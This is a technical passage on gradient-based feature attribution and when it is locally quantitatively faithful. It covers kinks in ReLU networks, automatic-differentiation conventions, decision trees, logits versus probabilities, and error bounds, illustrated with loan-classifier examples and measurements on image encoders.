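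Gradient scoring is globally qualitatively faithful to differentiable classifiers that are monotonic, such as the loan classifier. A classifier is monotonic if its output never changes direction as a single feature rises. Suppose the output never falls as income rises, and the gradient gives income a positive score at x. A small rise in income then raises the output, a small fall lowers it, and larger changes in the same direction can't undo either effect. The same argument works for negative scores. An applicant can therefore rely on the signs of the scores for changes of any size, although the predicted amounts may be far off.

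### What the direction test lets through

A method that gives every feature a score of 0 at every input passes the direction test for every classifier, because the test checks only positive and negative scores. It also passes the global version, even for σ(x²).

For the loan applicant at (1, 1), the local test accepts any income score that is zero or positive and any debt score that is zero or negative. The scores (0, 0), (100, −0.001) and (0.393, −0.197) all pass. The test rejects scores with misleading signs, but it can't detect when a method leaves out an important feature or exaggerates an unimportant one.

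Kampik and colleagues use an example to explain why their local definition leaves scores of 0 untested. In one of their networks, making an argument stronger first weakens another argument and then, past a strength of 0.5, strengthens it. At the turning point, the local effect is neither positive nor negative, but it isn't absent either. If a score of 0 had to mean "no effect", no score would be acceptable there. They therefore allow 0 to mean either that there is no local effect or that the effect changes direction, and a reader can't tell which from the score alone.

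A score of zero can also occur when the output rises whenever x rises, as it does for the classifier C(x) = σ(x³). The derivative is 3x² multiplied by the slope of the logistic function at x³, so the gradient at x = 0 is 0. A small step h from x = 0 changes the output by about h³/4. For example, a step of 0.1 raises it from 0.5 to about 0.50025, and a step of −0.1 lowers it to about 0.49975. The change per unit of step is about h²/4, which tends to 0 as h does.

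| Score at x = 0 | Local direction test | Strong local direction test | Local quantitative faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any negative score | fails | fails | fails |
| 0 | passes | fails | passes |
| Any positive score | passes | passes | fails |

A score of 100 passes both direction tests here, although it greatly overstates the effect of every small change. The only quantitatively faithful score is 0, which doesn't show that the feature has any effect. No method can therefore satisfy the requirements in the last two columns together for this classifier. Quantitative faithfulness guarantees that a nonzero score has the right sign, but not that a feature with an effect gets a nonzero score.

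The same example refutes a remark in the 2022 paper. After their result on monotonic classifiers, Potyka and colleagues say that gradient scoring has strong global faithfulness when the classifier is strictly monotonic, meaning that its output always rises, or always falls, as the feature rises. The classifier σ(x³) is strictly monotonic, but gradient scoring gives its feature a score of 0 at x = 0, even though any change to the feature there changes the output.

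The remark is true under the stricter condition that each feature's partial derivative is either positive at every input or negative at every input. The gradient then never gives a score of 0, and its signs are right for changes of any size. The loan classifier satisfies this condition because its weights are nonzero and the logistic function's slope is always positive.

### Whether the result is true by definition

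Mathematically, the definition of local quantitative faithfulness restates the definition of the derivative, so Proposition 4 gives no independent reason to prefer the gradient. Potyka and colleagues concede that whether scores should mean the gradient is a "philosophical question", which their theorem can't settle.

Many uniqueness theorems have been proved about attribution methods. They favour different methods without contradicting one another, because they start from different requirements. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) observes that papers starting from axioms usually conclude that only their own method satisfies them all, and it regards none of the usual axioms as absolutely necessary. Integrated Gradients, a prominent rival to the gradient, averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input to x and multiplies each entry by the change in that feature.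 *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom, 2023) proves that Integrated Gradients is the only method to satisfy each of several sets of axioms. One set combines completeness, which makes the scores add up to the difference in output between x and the reference, with linearity, proportionality and two other conditions.

Local quantitative faithfulness can conflict with an axiom called sensitivity. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) rejects gradients because they break this axiom. As Haufe and colleagues describe it, sensitivity requires a nonzero score for a feature if the input and the reference differ only in that feature and have different outputs. For σ(x³), take 0 as the input and −1 as the reference. The outputs are 0.5 and 0.269, so sensitivity requires a nonzero score, and Integrated Gradients gives 0.231. Local quantitative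 faithfulness requires a score of 0. Both scores are correct, but they measure different things, since 0.231 is the change in output from the reference to the input and 0 is the rate of change at the input.

Kampik and colleagues compared four ways of scoring the arguments in their networks. Under one smooth rule for combining strengths, only the gradient was quantitatively faithful to small changes. The Shapley value, which averages an argument's contribution over all subsets of the other arguments, was the only method whose scores added up to the total effect.

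Kampik and colleagues' simplest example makes a fairly strong case against the gradient. An argument starts with a strength of 0.5, and ten equally strong supporters raise it to about 0.995. Each supporter's Shapley value is about 0.05, but its gradient score is only about 0.001, because the argument's strength is already so close to its maximum that slightly changing one supporter's strength has almost no effect. They say that such small scores could be considered misleading, since the supporters together have a large effect. This is a good objection if the scores are meant to explain why the strength is so high, but a much weaker one if they are meant to predict the effect of a small change.

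A score based on removing a feature can also have the opposite sign from the gradient, and so predict the wrong direction for a small change. For the anomaly detector at −0.5, replacing the feature with its average value of 0 lowers the output from 0.562 to 0.5, so the removal score is about +0.062. The gradient is −0.246, because a slight increase moves the feature towards the average and also lowers the output.

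Haufe and colleagues want a nonzero score to indicate that the feature is statistically associated with the quantity the model predicts. The gradient also fails this standard. In their example with X₁ = Y − X₂, it gives X₂ a score of 1 although X₂ has no association with Y. They argue that faithfulness to a model is not enough for diagnosing faults in data, making scientific discoveries or choosing interventions.

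They also complain that many popular methods have no definition beyond their own algorithm, so that the method "defines the problem it solves". They point out that LIME was introduced without an account of which features it should highlight. This criticism applies less well to the 2022 definition, which requires accurate predictions of small changes and doesn't mention gradients or any procedure for computing scores. One can check any method's scores against this definition, and they can fail, so it isn't circular even though calculus already had a name for the scores that satisfy it.

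*Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) raises a broader worry that proving uniqueness from axioms makes a value-laden choice look objective. It objects in particular to axioms that require the effects of features to add up, since real-world effects often don't. The 2022 definition also adds effects, through the term h·s(x), but the objection is weaker here. For a differentiable classifier, the effects of sufficiently small changes do add up, to within an error that vanishes faster than the changes. The theorem still doesn't justify the choice to focus on small changes.

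A loan applicant who wants to know how the output responds to slight changes in income and debt has a question with one correct answer, and the gradient gives it. For larger changes, the best answer may be different. For example, the gradient of σ(x³) at x = 0 is 0, but if x is equally likely to move by any amount up to 1 in either direction, a score of about 0.14 has the smallest mean squared error. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers, but this is too pessimistic when the reader has a particular use in mind.

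## When does no score, or more than one, satisfy the definition?

The uniqueness proof assumed a differentiable classifier whose features can each vary while the others stay fixed. Many classifiers and datasets don't meet these conditions. No score satisfies the definition at points where the classifier is not differentiable, and many scores may satisfy it where the features can't vary freely.

### No score at a kink

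Some vector of scores satisfies the definition at a given input exactly when the classifier is differentiable there, because the condition on the scores is the same one that defines differentiability.

Many neural networks contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute max(0, x). The graph of this function is flat to the left of 0 and has a slope of 1 to the right, so it has a kink at 0. Suppose the score there is s. If x rises by a small step, the output rises by the same amount, and the error divided by the size of the step is 1 − s. If x falls, the output stays at 0 although the score predicts a fall, and this ratio is s. The definition requires both ratios to tend to 0, so s would have to be both 1 and 0. A score of 1/2 minimises the larger of the two ratios, but its error is still half the step, however small the step is.

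If x cannot be negative, however, only rises count at x = 0, and a score of 1 qualifies.

The definition covers every input, so a single kink in the output prevents any method from being locally quantitatively faithful to a classifier. However, *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a ReLU network is differentiable at almost every input, meaning the exceptions have zero total volume, like lines drawn on a plane. A random input from a continuous distribution has zero probability of being exactly at a kink, though it may be close to one.

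Real data can lie on kinks more often. Many image classifiers use max pooling, which replaces a small patch of values with the largest one. Boustany (2024), in *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff*, points out that max pooling has a kink wherever values tie for the largest, as they do in uniform regions of an image. If a patch contains the values (1, 1, 1, 1), raising any one of them raises the maximum by the same amount, but lowering any one leaves the maximum unchanged, so no score for any of the four values predicts both effects.

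### What software returns at a kink

Most software computes gradients by automatic differentiation. This method breaks a program into elementary operations, finds the derivative of each from a stored rule, and combines them with the chain rule, which multiplies the derivatives of successive operations. When every operation is differentiable, the result is the gradient.

ReLU has no derivative at 0, so software assigns a value there by convention. The machine-learning libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow use 0, the slope on the left, according to *Mathematical analysis of the gradients in deep learning* (2025). *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (2026) notes that this choice specifies what the software computes and is not a derivative in the classical sense. Boustany accepts any value from 0 to 1, the slope on the right.

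No convention can produce a qualifying score where the output has a kink. More surprisingly, a convention can produce a wrong score where the output is smooth. Bareilles, Gehret and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning as the Disciplined Construction of Tame Objects*, give this example:

f(x) = max(0, −x) + x − max(0, x).

The terms cancel for every x, so f and its derivative are always 0. At x = 0, however, the usual convention gives the three terms derivatives of 0, 1 and 0, and the software returns their sum, 1. If a classifier applied the logistic function σ to f(x), its output would be 0.5 for every input, but automatic differentiation would give the feature a score of 0.25 at x = 0.

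Changing the convention doesn't solve the problem. If the software uses a slope of a for ReLU at 0, it returns 1 − 2a for this function, which is correct only when a = 1/2. But the function max(0, max(0, x)) − max(0, x) is also always 0, because applying ReLU twice has the same effect as applying it once. For that function the software returns a² − a, which is −1/4 when a = 1/2, so no value of a gives the right answer for both functions.

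At a real kink, the returned value may not lie between the slopes on the two sides. Bareilles and colleagues use the function max(0, x) − ½ max(0, −x), whose slope is 1/2 to the left of 0 and 1 to the right, but the usual convention gives 0. Traoré (2026), in *Piecewise smooth functions and conservative fields*, writes the absolute value |x| in three pieces: −x for negative inputs, 2x at exactly 0, and x for positive inputs. This program computes |x| correctly, but differentiating the piece for 0 gives 2, although the slopes on the two sides are −1 and 1. The score therefore depends on how the program is written as well as on the function it computes.

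### What holds at almost every input

These errors need not be rare just because kinks are. *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions* (Lee, Yu and colleagues, 2020) shows that a program can send every input to the same kink. For example, if one operation always returns y = 1/2 and the next computes max(0, y − 1/2) + 1/2, the result is constant, but the ReLU is at its kink for every input. Bareilles and colleagues also reproduce an experiment in which random ReLU networks, given random inputs, sometimes evaluated a ReLU exactly at 0.

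Lee and colleagues construct two continuous functions, each differentiable almost everywhere, for which the chain rule fails on a set of inputs with positive volume, whatever derivative values one assigns at the kinks. These functions are much more irregular than those in ordinary networks. Lee and colleagues also prove that automatic differentiation is correct at almost every input for programs built from analytic pieces, which equal their own Taylor series, when analytic functions also describe the boundaries between pieces. Nearly all functions in deep learning belong to this class.

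Bolte and Pauwels (2020), in *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning*, developed a more general theory. A conservative field D assigns a set of vectors D(x) to each input x. For a function f and any suitably regular path x(t) through the inputs, it must satisfy

d/dt f(x(t)) = v · x′(t) for every v in D(x(t)), at almost every time t.

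Every vector in the set must give the right rate of change along the path at almost every time. With one feature and a kink at 0, the set at 0 can still contain wrong slopes. If a path passes through 0 in an instant, that instant doesn't count under "almost every time". If the path stays at 0, its velocity is 0, so every vector correctly predicts no change.

Bolte and Pauwels prove that D(x) contains only the gradient, except on a set of inputs with zero volume. Their proof uses straight lines in the direction of each feature. Along almost all of each line, any vector chosen from the field must give the correct rate of change, so its entries equal the partial derivatives at almost every input. They also prove that automatic differentiation returns vectors from such a field for a broad class of programs, including ReLU networks. The scores that automatic differentiation gives for these networks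 therefore satisfy the condition in the 2022 definition at almost every input.

Traoré extends the result to any continuous function made of finitely many smooth pieces, even if the boundaries between the pieces are too irregular for the earlier geometric theory. The extension matters little in practice for attribution, since Traoré notes that the earlier theory already covers ReLU networks. *TorchLean* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof in Lean that automatic differentiation computes derivatives correctly. It leaves open whether the values assigned by convention at kinks are valid generalised derivatives.

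None of these theorems guarantees the score at a particular input. Traoré gives an extreme example for a constant function, whose derivative is 0 everywhere. One valid conservative field for this function contains every number from −3 to 2 at the inputs 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and only 0 at all other inputs.

Computing the scores twice at an input, with the ReLU's slope at its kink set to 0 and then to 1, can reveal a problem there. If the scores differ, they depend on the choice of slope, but they may still be wrong if they agree. For example, |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and at x = 0 the software returns a − a = 0 for any slope a, although no score satisfies the definition there.

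The theorems also assume exact arithmetic. Boustany compared two programs that compute the maximum of four numbers but handle ties differently. When all four numbers equal 1.4t, the difference between the programs' outputs should have a derivative of 0 with respect to t. In 32-bit arithmetic, the software returned about 0.00000006 at every t tested. This error is negligible, but in 16-bit networks with max pooling, Boustany found much larger discrepancies throughout the range of weights tested. Those experiments measured derivatives with respect to the network's weights, so they don't show how often the scores of input features are wrong.

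### Decision trees

A decision tree uses a series of thresholds to divide inputs into groups and gives every input in a group the same output. For example, a bank's tree might give a repayment probability of 0.8 to applicants who earn at least 40 thousand dollars and 0.3 to everyone else. For an applicant who earns 39 thousand, changing income by less than 1 thousand does not change this probability. An income score of 0 therefore predicts the effect of small changes exactly, and no other score qualifies.

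The score is also 0 for someone who earns 10 thousand, and for everyone else whose income isn't exactly 40 thousand. The tree ignores debt, so debt has a score of 0 too. These scores are correct, but they don't show that the tree uses income, where its threshold is, or which applicants are close to it.

At exactly 40 thousand, no score qualifies. Any fall in income lowers the output by 0.5, so with a score of 0, a fall of 0.01 thousand gives an error ratio of −50, and smaller falls give ratios even further from zero. A nonzero score doesn't help, because its predicted change shrinks to zero as the fall gets smaller, while the actual change stays at 0.5. Random forests and gradient-boosted trees combine many trees, so they have more thresholds, but their outputs are also constant between thresholds.

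*Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2022) recommends replacing the derivative with the change in output for a chosen step. For the applicant who earns 39 thousand, a rise of 2 thousand changes the output by 0.5 because it crosses the threshold, while a rise of 500 doesn't change it. This change applies only to the chosen step and is not a rate, so anyone who reports it must also report the step. The paper also suggests computing the change for many people and looking at the spread, which can show how often the step crosses a threshold.

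### Features with isolated values

If a feature takes only isolated values, every score satisfies the condition. Suppose a bank uses an applicant's number of dependants as a feature, and the applicant has two. The nearest other values are one and three. The limit restricts the error only for changes smaller than some radius, and no change to this feature is smaller than 1/2, so any score satisfies the condition at that radius, whether it is 0 or 100.

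If the bank also uses income, small enough perturbations can change income but not the number of dependants. The condition still determines the income score, but any score for dependants satisfies it.

Potyka and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring every feature to be continuous. They blame discrete data, such as word occurrences and whole-number pixel values, for the noisy gradient scores that others have observed in language and vision. A network can accept a pixel value of 127.5, so the gradient still exists, but it describes changes smaller than the image format can record. Their explanation is plausible but untested, since their experiments use only continuous features.

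For a category, it makes more sense to report how much the output changes when the category changes. Scholbeck and colleagues do this for individual observations, for example by asking how a model's predicted house price would change if a district bordered the river. In the earlier example of a biased bank, removing the high earner from the penalised ethnic group raises the output from 0.2 to 0.8, a difference of 0.6 that shows the bias hidden by the income-only stand-in.

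### Features that cannot vary freely

Some features can't change one at a time. Suppose a bank records the shares of an applicant's income that come from wages, self-employment and investments. The shares must add up to 1, so the changes in them must add up to 0. Adding the same number to all three scores therefore doesn't affect the predicted change.

For example, let the output be σ(2x₁ + x₂), where x₁ is the share from wages and x₂ the share from self-employment. For an applicant with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the output is about 0.786. These three vectors of scores all satisfy the condition:

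| Scores | Wages | Self-employment | Investments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.337 | 0.168 | 0 |
| Gradient minus 0.168 | 0.168 | 0 | −0.168 |
| Gradient minus 0.337 | 0 | −0.168 | −0.337 |

Each vector predicts that moving 0.01 of the applicant's income from investments to wages will raise the output by 0.0034, and the actual rise is 0.0033. Only the differences between scores have a fixed meaning here. The sign of an individual score is not meaningful, because the investment score can be negative, zero or positive depending on the constant added to every score.

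As in the uniqueness proof, if two vectors s and w both qualify, then h·(w − s) must shrink faster than ‖h‖ as h approaches zero, but now only for allowed changes h. On a flat set such as this one, any allowed change can be scaled down and remain allowed. Scaling shrinks h·(w − s) and ‖h‖ by the same factor, so h·(w − s) must be zero, which means w − s is orthogonal to every allowed change. Conversely, adding any such orthogonal vector to qualifying scores gives scores that also qualify.

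A similar rule holds when the possible inputs lie on a curved surface. Researchers often suppose that realistic images lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the number of pixels. Small movements from x along a curved surface are almost parallel to its tangent plane, the flat surface that touches it at x, so the definition fixes the scores only up to adding a vector perpendicular to that plane. One standard choice is to remove the perpendicular part of the gradient, which gives what Bareilles and colleagues call the Riemannian gradient.

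Two classifiers can give the same output everywhere on a surface but have very different gradients there. On the circle x₁² + x₂² = 1, the classifiers σ(x₁) and σ(x₁ + 5(x₁² + x₂² − 1)) give the same outputs, because x₁² + x₂² − 1 is 0. At (0, 1), their gradients are (0.25, 0) and (0.25, 2.5). A small step along the circle from this point changes x₁ but barely changes x₂, so both gradients correctly predict the change in output. The second classifier's score of 2.5 for x₂ describes only how its output changes when the input moves off the circle.

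A user who wants to know how a classifier responds to realistic changes may therefore prefer the Riemannian gradient. Someone worried about tampering needs the full gradient, because an attacker can submit inputs that no natural process would produce. If the data lie near the surface but not exactly on it, the definition determines the perpendicular part of the gradient, but that part may depend on behaviour that the training data barely constrained.

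### Units and other ways of recording a feature

Changing a feature's unit rescales its score and does not affect the predicted change in output, but it can reverse the ranking of the features. The earlier loan applicant had scores of 0.008 for income and −0.015 for debt, both per thousand dollars, so debt ranks first. If the standard deviation among applicants is 20 thousand dollars for income and 5 thousand for debt, the scores per standard deviation are 0.16 and −0.075, so income ranks first.

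Scholbeck and colleagues mention one standard deviation as a possible step size. Neither ranking of the applicant's features is more faithful than the other, because the definition concerns predicted changes, not rankings.

Taking a logarithm does more than change the unit. If the bank records the natural logarithm of income, the applicant's score becomes 0.008 × 40 = 0.32, because the applicant earns 40 thousand. For a 1% rise in income, both the original and the logarithmic score predict a rise in the output of about 0.0032. If income doubles, the original score predicts a rise of 0.32 and the logarithmic score a rise of 0.22. Both scores are locally quantitatively faithful, but their predictions agree only for small changes.

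### Explaining the probability or the logit

A neural network that classifies inputs usually computes a number called a logit for each class and then converts the logits to probabilities. If the logits are z₁, …, z_n, the softmax function gives class c the probability

p_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_n)).

Attribution methods can explain either a probability or a logit. The gradient of a logit satisfies the definition if we replace the probability with the logit, but it then predicts changes in the logit.

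To compare the two gradients, we can differentiate the softmax function. Raising z_c alone raises p_c at a rate of p_c(1 − p_c), and raising another logit z_i lowers it at a rate of p_c p_i. The chain rule combines these effects. For a feature x_j, it gives

∂p_c/∂x_j = p_c (∂z_c/∂x_j − Σᵢ pᵢ ∂zᵢ/∂x_j).

The sum is the probability-weighted average of the logits' rates. A feature therefore raises the probability of a class only if the rate of that class's logit is above this average.

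With two classes, the formula becomes p₁p₂(∂z₁/∂x_j − ∂z₂/∂x_j). The factor p₁p₂ is positive and the same for every feature, so the difference between the logits ranks the features in the same order as the probability. Logistic regression has only one logit, which corresponds to this difference, so explaining the logit preserves the ranking. If a network computes two logits, explaining only one of them may change the ranking. For instance, if income raises both logits equally, it has no effect on the probability, even if its score for z₁ is large.

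With three or more classes, the ranking can also change. Suppose a bank's network gives an applicant probabilities of 0.5 for repaying on time, 0.4 for repaying late and 0.1 for defaulting. The next table gives invented rates of change for three features, each measured in a convenient unit.

| Feature | Logit for on time | Logit for late | Logit for default | Probability of on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
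| Income | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Savings | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Years in current job | 1 | 2 | 0 | −0.15 |

For income, the weighted average of the logit rates is 0.5 × 3 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, so the probability of repaying on time rises at a rate of 0.5 × (3 − 2.8) = 0.10. Income has a higher score than savings for the logit of repaying on time, but a much lower score for the probability. Years in the current job have a positive score for the logit but a negative one for the probability, because they raise the logit for late repayment even faster.

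Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, identify a more basic problem with logits. Adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, because the addition cancels in the softmax formula. If we add ten times the applicant's savings to all three logits, the savings score for the on-time logit rises from 2 to 12, but the bank would make the same decision about every applicant. Two networks with identical outputs can therefore have very different logit scores. This is a strong reason to explain the probability when we want to know how the output changes.

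*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) nevertheless says that the choice between logits and probabilities "remains debated", though most methods in its area use logits. The paper studies Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to highlight the parts of an image relevant to a class. It proves that the Grad-CAM heatmap for a class's probability is a weighted sum of the differences between that class's logit heatmap and those of the other classes. Explaining the probability therefore subtracts evidence that also supports other classes.

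Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities too, but they make an exception for methods such as Grad-CAM, because the gradient of a probability is almost zero when the probability is close to 0 or 1. For example, in a logistic regression with an income weight of 2, the income score is about 0.002 when the probability is 0.999.

The log-odds, ln(C/(1 − C)), avoid this difficulty without changing the ranking. Their gradient is the gradient of C divided by C(1 − C), a positive number that is the same for every feature. With log-odds, the income score in the logistic regression is 2 at every input. In the three-class example, the scores for income, savings and years in the current job become 0.4, 2 and −0.6, with the same ranking and signs as for the probability.

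## How large is the error for a change of realistic size?

The definition doesn't fix how small a change must be for the gradient to predict it well. For a 0.1 rise in income, the prediction is off by about 5% at the first bank in the earlier example and by 44% at the second, where the gradient changes much faster with the input. A limit on how fast the gradient changes also limits the error.

### A limit on the error

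Suppose the gradients at any two inputs x and y differ by at most β times the distance between the inputs, so that ‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≤ β‖x − y‖. The error of the gradient's prediction then satisfies

|e(h)| ≤ (β/2)‖h‖².

To derive this, move the input from x to x + h along a straight line. After a fraction t of the way, the output is changing at a rate of g(x + th)·h per unit of t, and the integral of this rate from t = 0 to t = 1 is the total change in output. The prediction h·g(x) assumes that the rate stays at its starting value. The error is therefore the integral of the difference:

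e(h) = ∫₀¹ (g(x + th) − g(x))·h dt.

At fraction t the input has moved t‖h‖, so the gradient has changed by at most βt‖h‖ and the integrand is at most βt‖h‖². Integrating from t = 0 to 1 gives the bound, β‖h‖²/2. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) uses the same inequality to determine when a gradient provides any information about the rest of a model.

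Dividing the bound by ‖h‖ leaves (β/2)‖h‖, which tends to 0 as h shrinks. A finite β therefore implies that the gradient is faithful and that its error shrinks at least as fast as ‖h‖². Some differentiable classifiers have no finite β. For the earlier example C(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−|x|^1.5)), the error at x = 0 is about |h|^1.5/4, which exceeds any fixed multiple of h² once h is small enough.

For a smooth classifier with one feature, β is the largest absolute value of the second derivative. With several features, it is the largest curvature in any direction. β only has to limit the curvature on the line from x to x + h, so a smaller β that is valid there gives a tighter bound.

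### From the error to a radius

An error of 0.01 is small if the predicted change is 0.5 and large if it is 0.02. Suppose the input moves a distance r in the direction of a vector u of length 1. The predicted change is r(u·g), and the error is at most (β/2)r². The error is therefore at most a fraction p of the predicted change if

r ≤ 2p|u·g|/β.

When the input moves along the gradient, u·g equals ‖g‖, so the radius for 10% accuracy is 0.2‖g‖/β. In a direction orthogonal to the gradient, the formula gives a radius of zero, because the predicted change is zero and any actual change is more than 10% of that.

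For a logistic regression with weights w, the earlier limit on the logistic function's second derivative gives a β of about 0.0962‖w‖². This is about 0.48 for the first bank, whose weights are 2 and −1, and about 48 for the second, whose weights are 20 and −10. For the applicant at (1, 1), the second bank's gradient is ten times as long but its β is a hundred times as large, so the 10% radius along the gradient is about 0.18 for the first bank and 0.018 for the second.

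The next table gives the predicted and actual changes in the probability of repayment when only income rises, with the error as a percentage of the predicted change.

| Rise in income | Predicted, first bank | Actual, first bank | Error | Predicted, second bank | Actual, second bank | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0039 | 0.0039 | 0.5% | 0.039 | 0.037 | 5% |
| 0.02 | 0.0079 | 0.0078 | 0.9% | 0.079 | 0.071 | 10% |
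| 0.1 | 0.039 | 0.037 | 5% | 0.393 | 0.222 | 44% |
| 0.2 | 0.079 | 0.071 | 10% | 0.786 | 0.262 | 67% |
| 1 | 0.393 | 0.222 | 44% | 3.93 | 0.269 | 93% |

The second bank has the same percentage errors when the income rise is a tenth as large, because the error depends only on how far the log-odds move. For this applicant, the bound guarantees accuracy to within 10% as long as the log-odds change by at most 0.41, whatever the weights are. That limit corresponds to an income rise of 0.2 at the first bank and 0.02 at the second.

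The bound is nearly exact here, since the prediction's error reaches 10% when the log-odds rise by 0.42. It is looser for an applicant with a probability of 0.5, where the logistic function has no curvature. For that applicant, the bound guarantees an error within 10% for log-odds changes of up to 0.52, but the error stays within 10% up to about 1.17.

### Saturated outputs

The radius can also be short because the gradient is tiny. For example, at x = 1 the one-feature classifier C(x) = σ(20x) has an output of 0.999999998 and a gradient of about 0.00000004. Moving x to 0 lowers the output to 0.5, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.00000004, about 12 million times too small.

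Almost all of the fall happens near the end of the move. The output is still 0.99995 at x = 0.5 and 0.98 at x = 0.2. An output is saturated when, as here, it is so close to its maximum or minimum that small changes in the input barely affect it.

The general bound is too loose to help here. The largest curvature of σ(20x) gives a β of about 38, which limits the error of a full step from 1 to 0 to about 19, even though a probability can't change by more than 1. The same β gives a 10% radius of about 0.0000000002. The true radius is much larger, about 0.009, because the curvature near x = 1 is far below its maximum. A β that is valid only near x = 1 gives about 0.008.

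The tiny score correctly predicts that slightly changing x will barely affect the output, but it would be badly wrong to conclude that x doesn't matter, since x is the classifier's only feature. For the larger move, explaining the log-odds works perfectly for this classifier. The log-odds are 20x, so their gradient is 20 everywhere, and it correctly predicts a fall from 20 to 0. This remedy is less reliable for deep networks, whose log-odds are not linear in the input.

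*Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* (The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, 2017) reports that Inception, an image classifier, gave the label "fireboat" a probability of 0.999961 for a photograph of one. Multiplying each pixel value by its gradient and summing the products predicts how much this probability will fall if the image turns black. The predicted fall was 0.000046, but the actual fall is nearly 1, because the network gives a black image almost no probability of being a fireboat. When the researchers brightened the image gradually from black, the probability levelled off once the image reached about a fifth of its full brightness.

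The blog post concludes that gradients are a poor way to attribute predictions and proposes Integrated Gradients instead. As with the ten supporting arguments in Kampik and colleagues' example, the gradient can't account for the whole difference in output, but the definition requires it to predict only the effect of slight changes. The post also objects that the gradient highlighted pixels below a bridge that seem irrelevant to the boat. This objection is about plausibility, because the post doesn't test whether slightly changing those pixels had the predicted effect.

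A simpler example in the post is the function min(x, 5) at x = 8. The gradient there is 0, which correctly predicts that the output won't change if x falls by less than 3. But if x falls to 0, the output drops by 5. So a score can be accurate for fairly large changes and still fail to describe the feature's effect over the range the reader cares about.

### ReLU networks

A ReLU network divides its inputs into regions within which no neuron switches between active and inactive. Each logit is a linear function of the input within a region, so its gradient predicts changes in the logit exactly until the input reaches the region's edge.

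Softmax makes the class probabilities nonlinear even within a region. With two classes, the network is a logistic regression inside each region, and its weights are the gradient of the difference between the two logits. If that gradient is (20, −10) for an applicant with a probability of 0.7311, the errors in the probability are the same as the second bank's, however large the region is.

The gradient can jump at the edge of a region, so no finite β covers both sides. Suppose the edge is a distance ρ away and a logit's rate of change along the path jumps by J there. At a distance r past the edge, but before the next one, the input has moved ρ + r in total and the error in the logit is Jr. If J is small, the prediction can stay useful well past the edge. The logit's prediction is certain to be exact up to the edge, but ρ doesn't determine when it becomes bad.

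Hanin and Rolnick (2019) studied the distance from an input to the edge of its linear region in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*. Let a(x) be the number that a neuron passes to its ReLU at input x. The ReLU has a kink at a = 0, and if a stays linear, the input must move at least |a(x)|/‖∇a(x)‖ to reach it. The distance to the edge of the region is the smallest of these distances over all the neurons that affect the output.

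They prove that in a randomly initialised network with n neurons, the average distance from a random input to the nearest edge is at least a constant divided by n. On average, the total surface area of the edges in a given volume grows only in proportion to n, so the inputs within a small distance d of an edge fill a share of the volume roughly proportional to nd. If d is a small enough constant divided by n, a fixed share of inputs lies further than d from every edge, and the average distance is at least that share times d. The bound applies only to the average, so individual inputs can be much closer to an edge.

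Hanin and Rolnick then trained fully connected networks on MNIST, handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. They measured the distance at 10,000 random points with the same mean and variance per pixel as the data. Throughout training, the average distance stayed between about 0.4 and 1.5 divided by the number of neurons. It rose quickly early in training and then fell more slowly. For a network with three layers of 64 neurons, the range is about 0.002 to 0.008. In one small network, the distance at individual points varied over many orders of magnitude.

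*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) describes later experiments in which networks were trained for much longer. Late in training, the number of regions near the data dropped sharply, and the networks became harder to fool with small changes to the input. According to *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (2026), the regions move away from the data and towards the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. A logit's gradient may then be exact over a longer distance for a typical data point, but less so for inputs near the boundary, whose explanations often matter most.

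### Measurements on image networks

In *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) measured how far from an image linear predictions hold in modern image encoders. An encoder turns an image into a vector called an embedding, which a final layer can convert into class scores. For each image, they moved the input by increasing amounts in 2,048 random directions and compared how the embedding moved with what its derivatives predicted. They averaged measures of the match in length and in direction over all the random directions, and recorded the first step size at which either was off by more than 10%.

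Step sizes are measured in gray levels. A step of one gray level is a root-mean-square change of 1 in the colour values, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. For an image with 150,528 colour values scaled to between 0 and 1, that step has a Euclidean norm of about 1.52.

Across 1,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the median radius was below a third of a gray level for all seven main encoders. It was 0.15 for ResNet-50, 0.12 for ConvNeXt-T and 0.16 for ViT-S/16, all three trained to classify the images. The medians ranged from 0.05 for CLIP to 0.31 for DINOv2. Rounding colour values to whole numbers changes an image by about 0.29 gray levels, so for most of these encoders the linear prediction fails for changes smaller than the rounding error.

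These radii are root-mean-square averages over the whole image, so a change to only a few pixels can be much larger at the same radius. A step of 0.15 gray levels has the same norm as changing a single colour value by 58. But the experiment used random directions, so it doesn't show that the prediction would hold for that change.

The radius was even smaller in the direction to which the embedding is most sensitive. For four of the seven encoders, the median radius was at or below 0.0066 gray levels, the smallest step in the experiment. At a step of about one gray level in that direction, the embedding typically moved less than a fifth as far as predicted. In random directions, the embedding moved further than predicted at smaller steps and less far than predicted only at larger ones.

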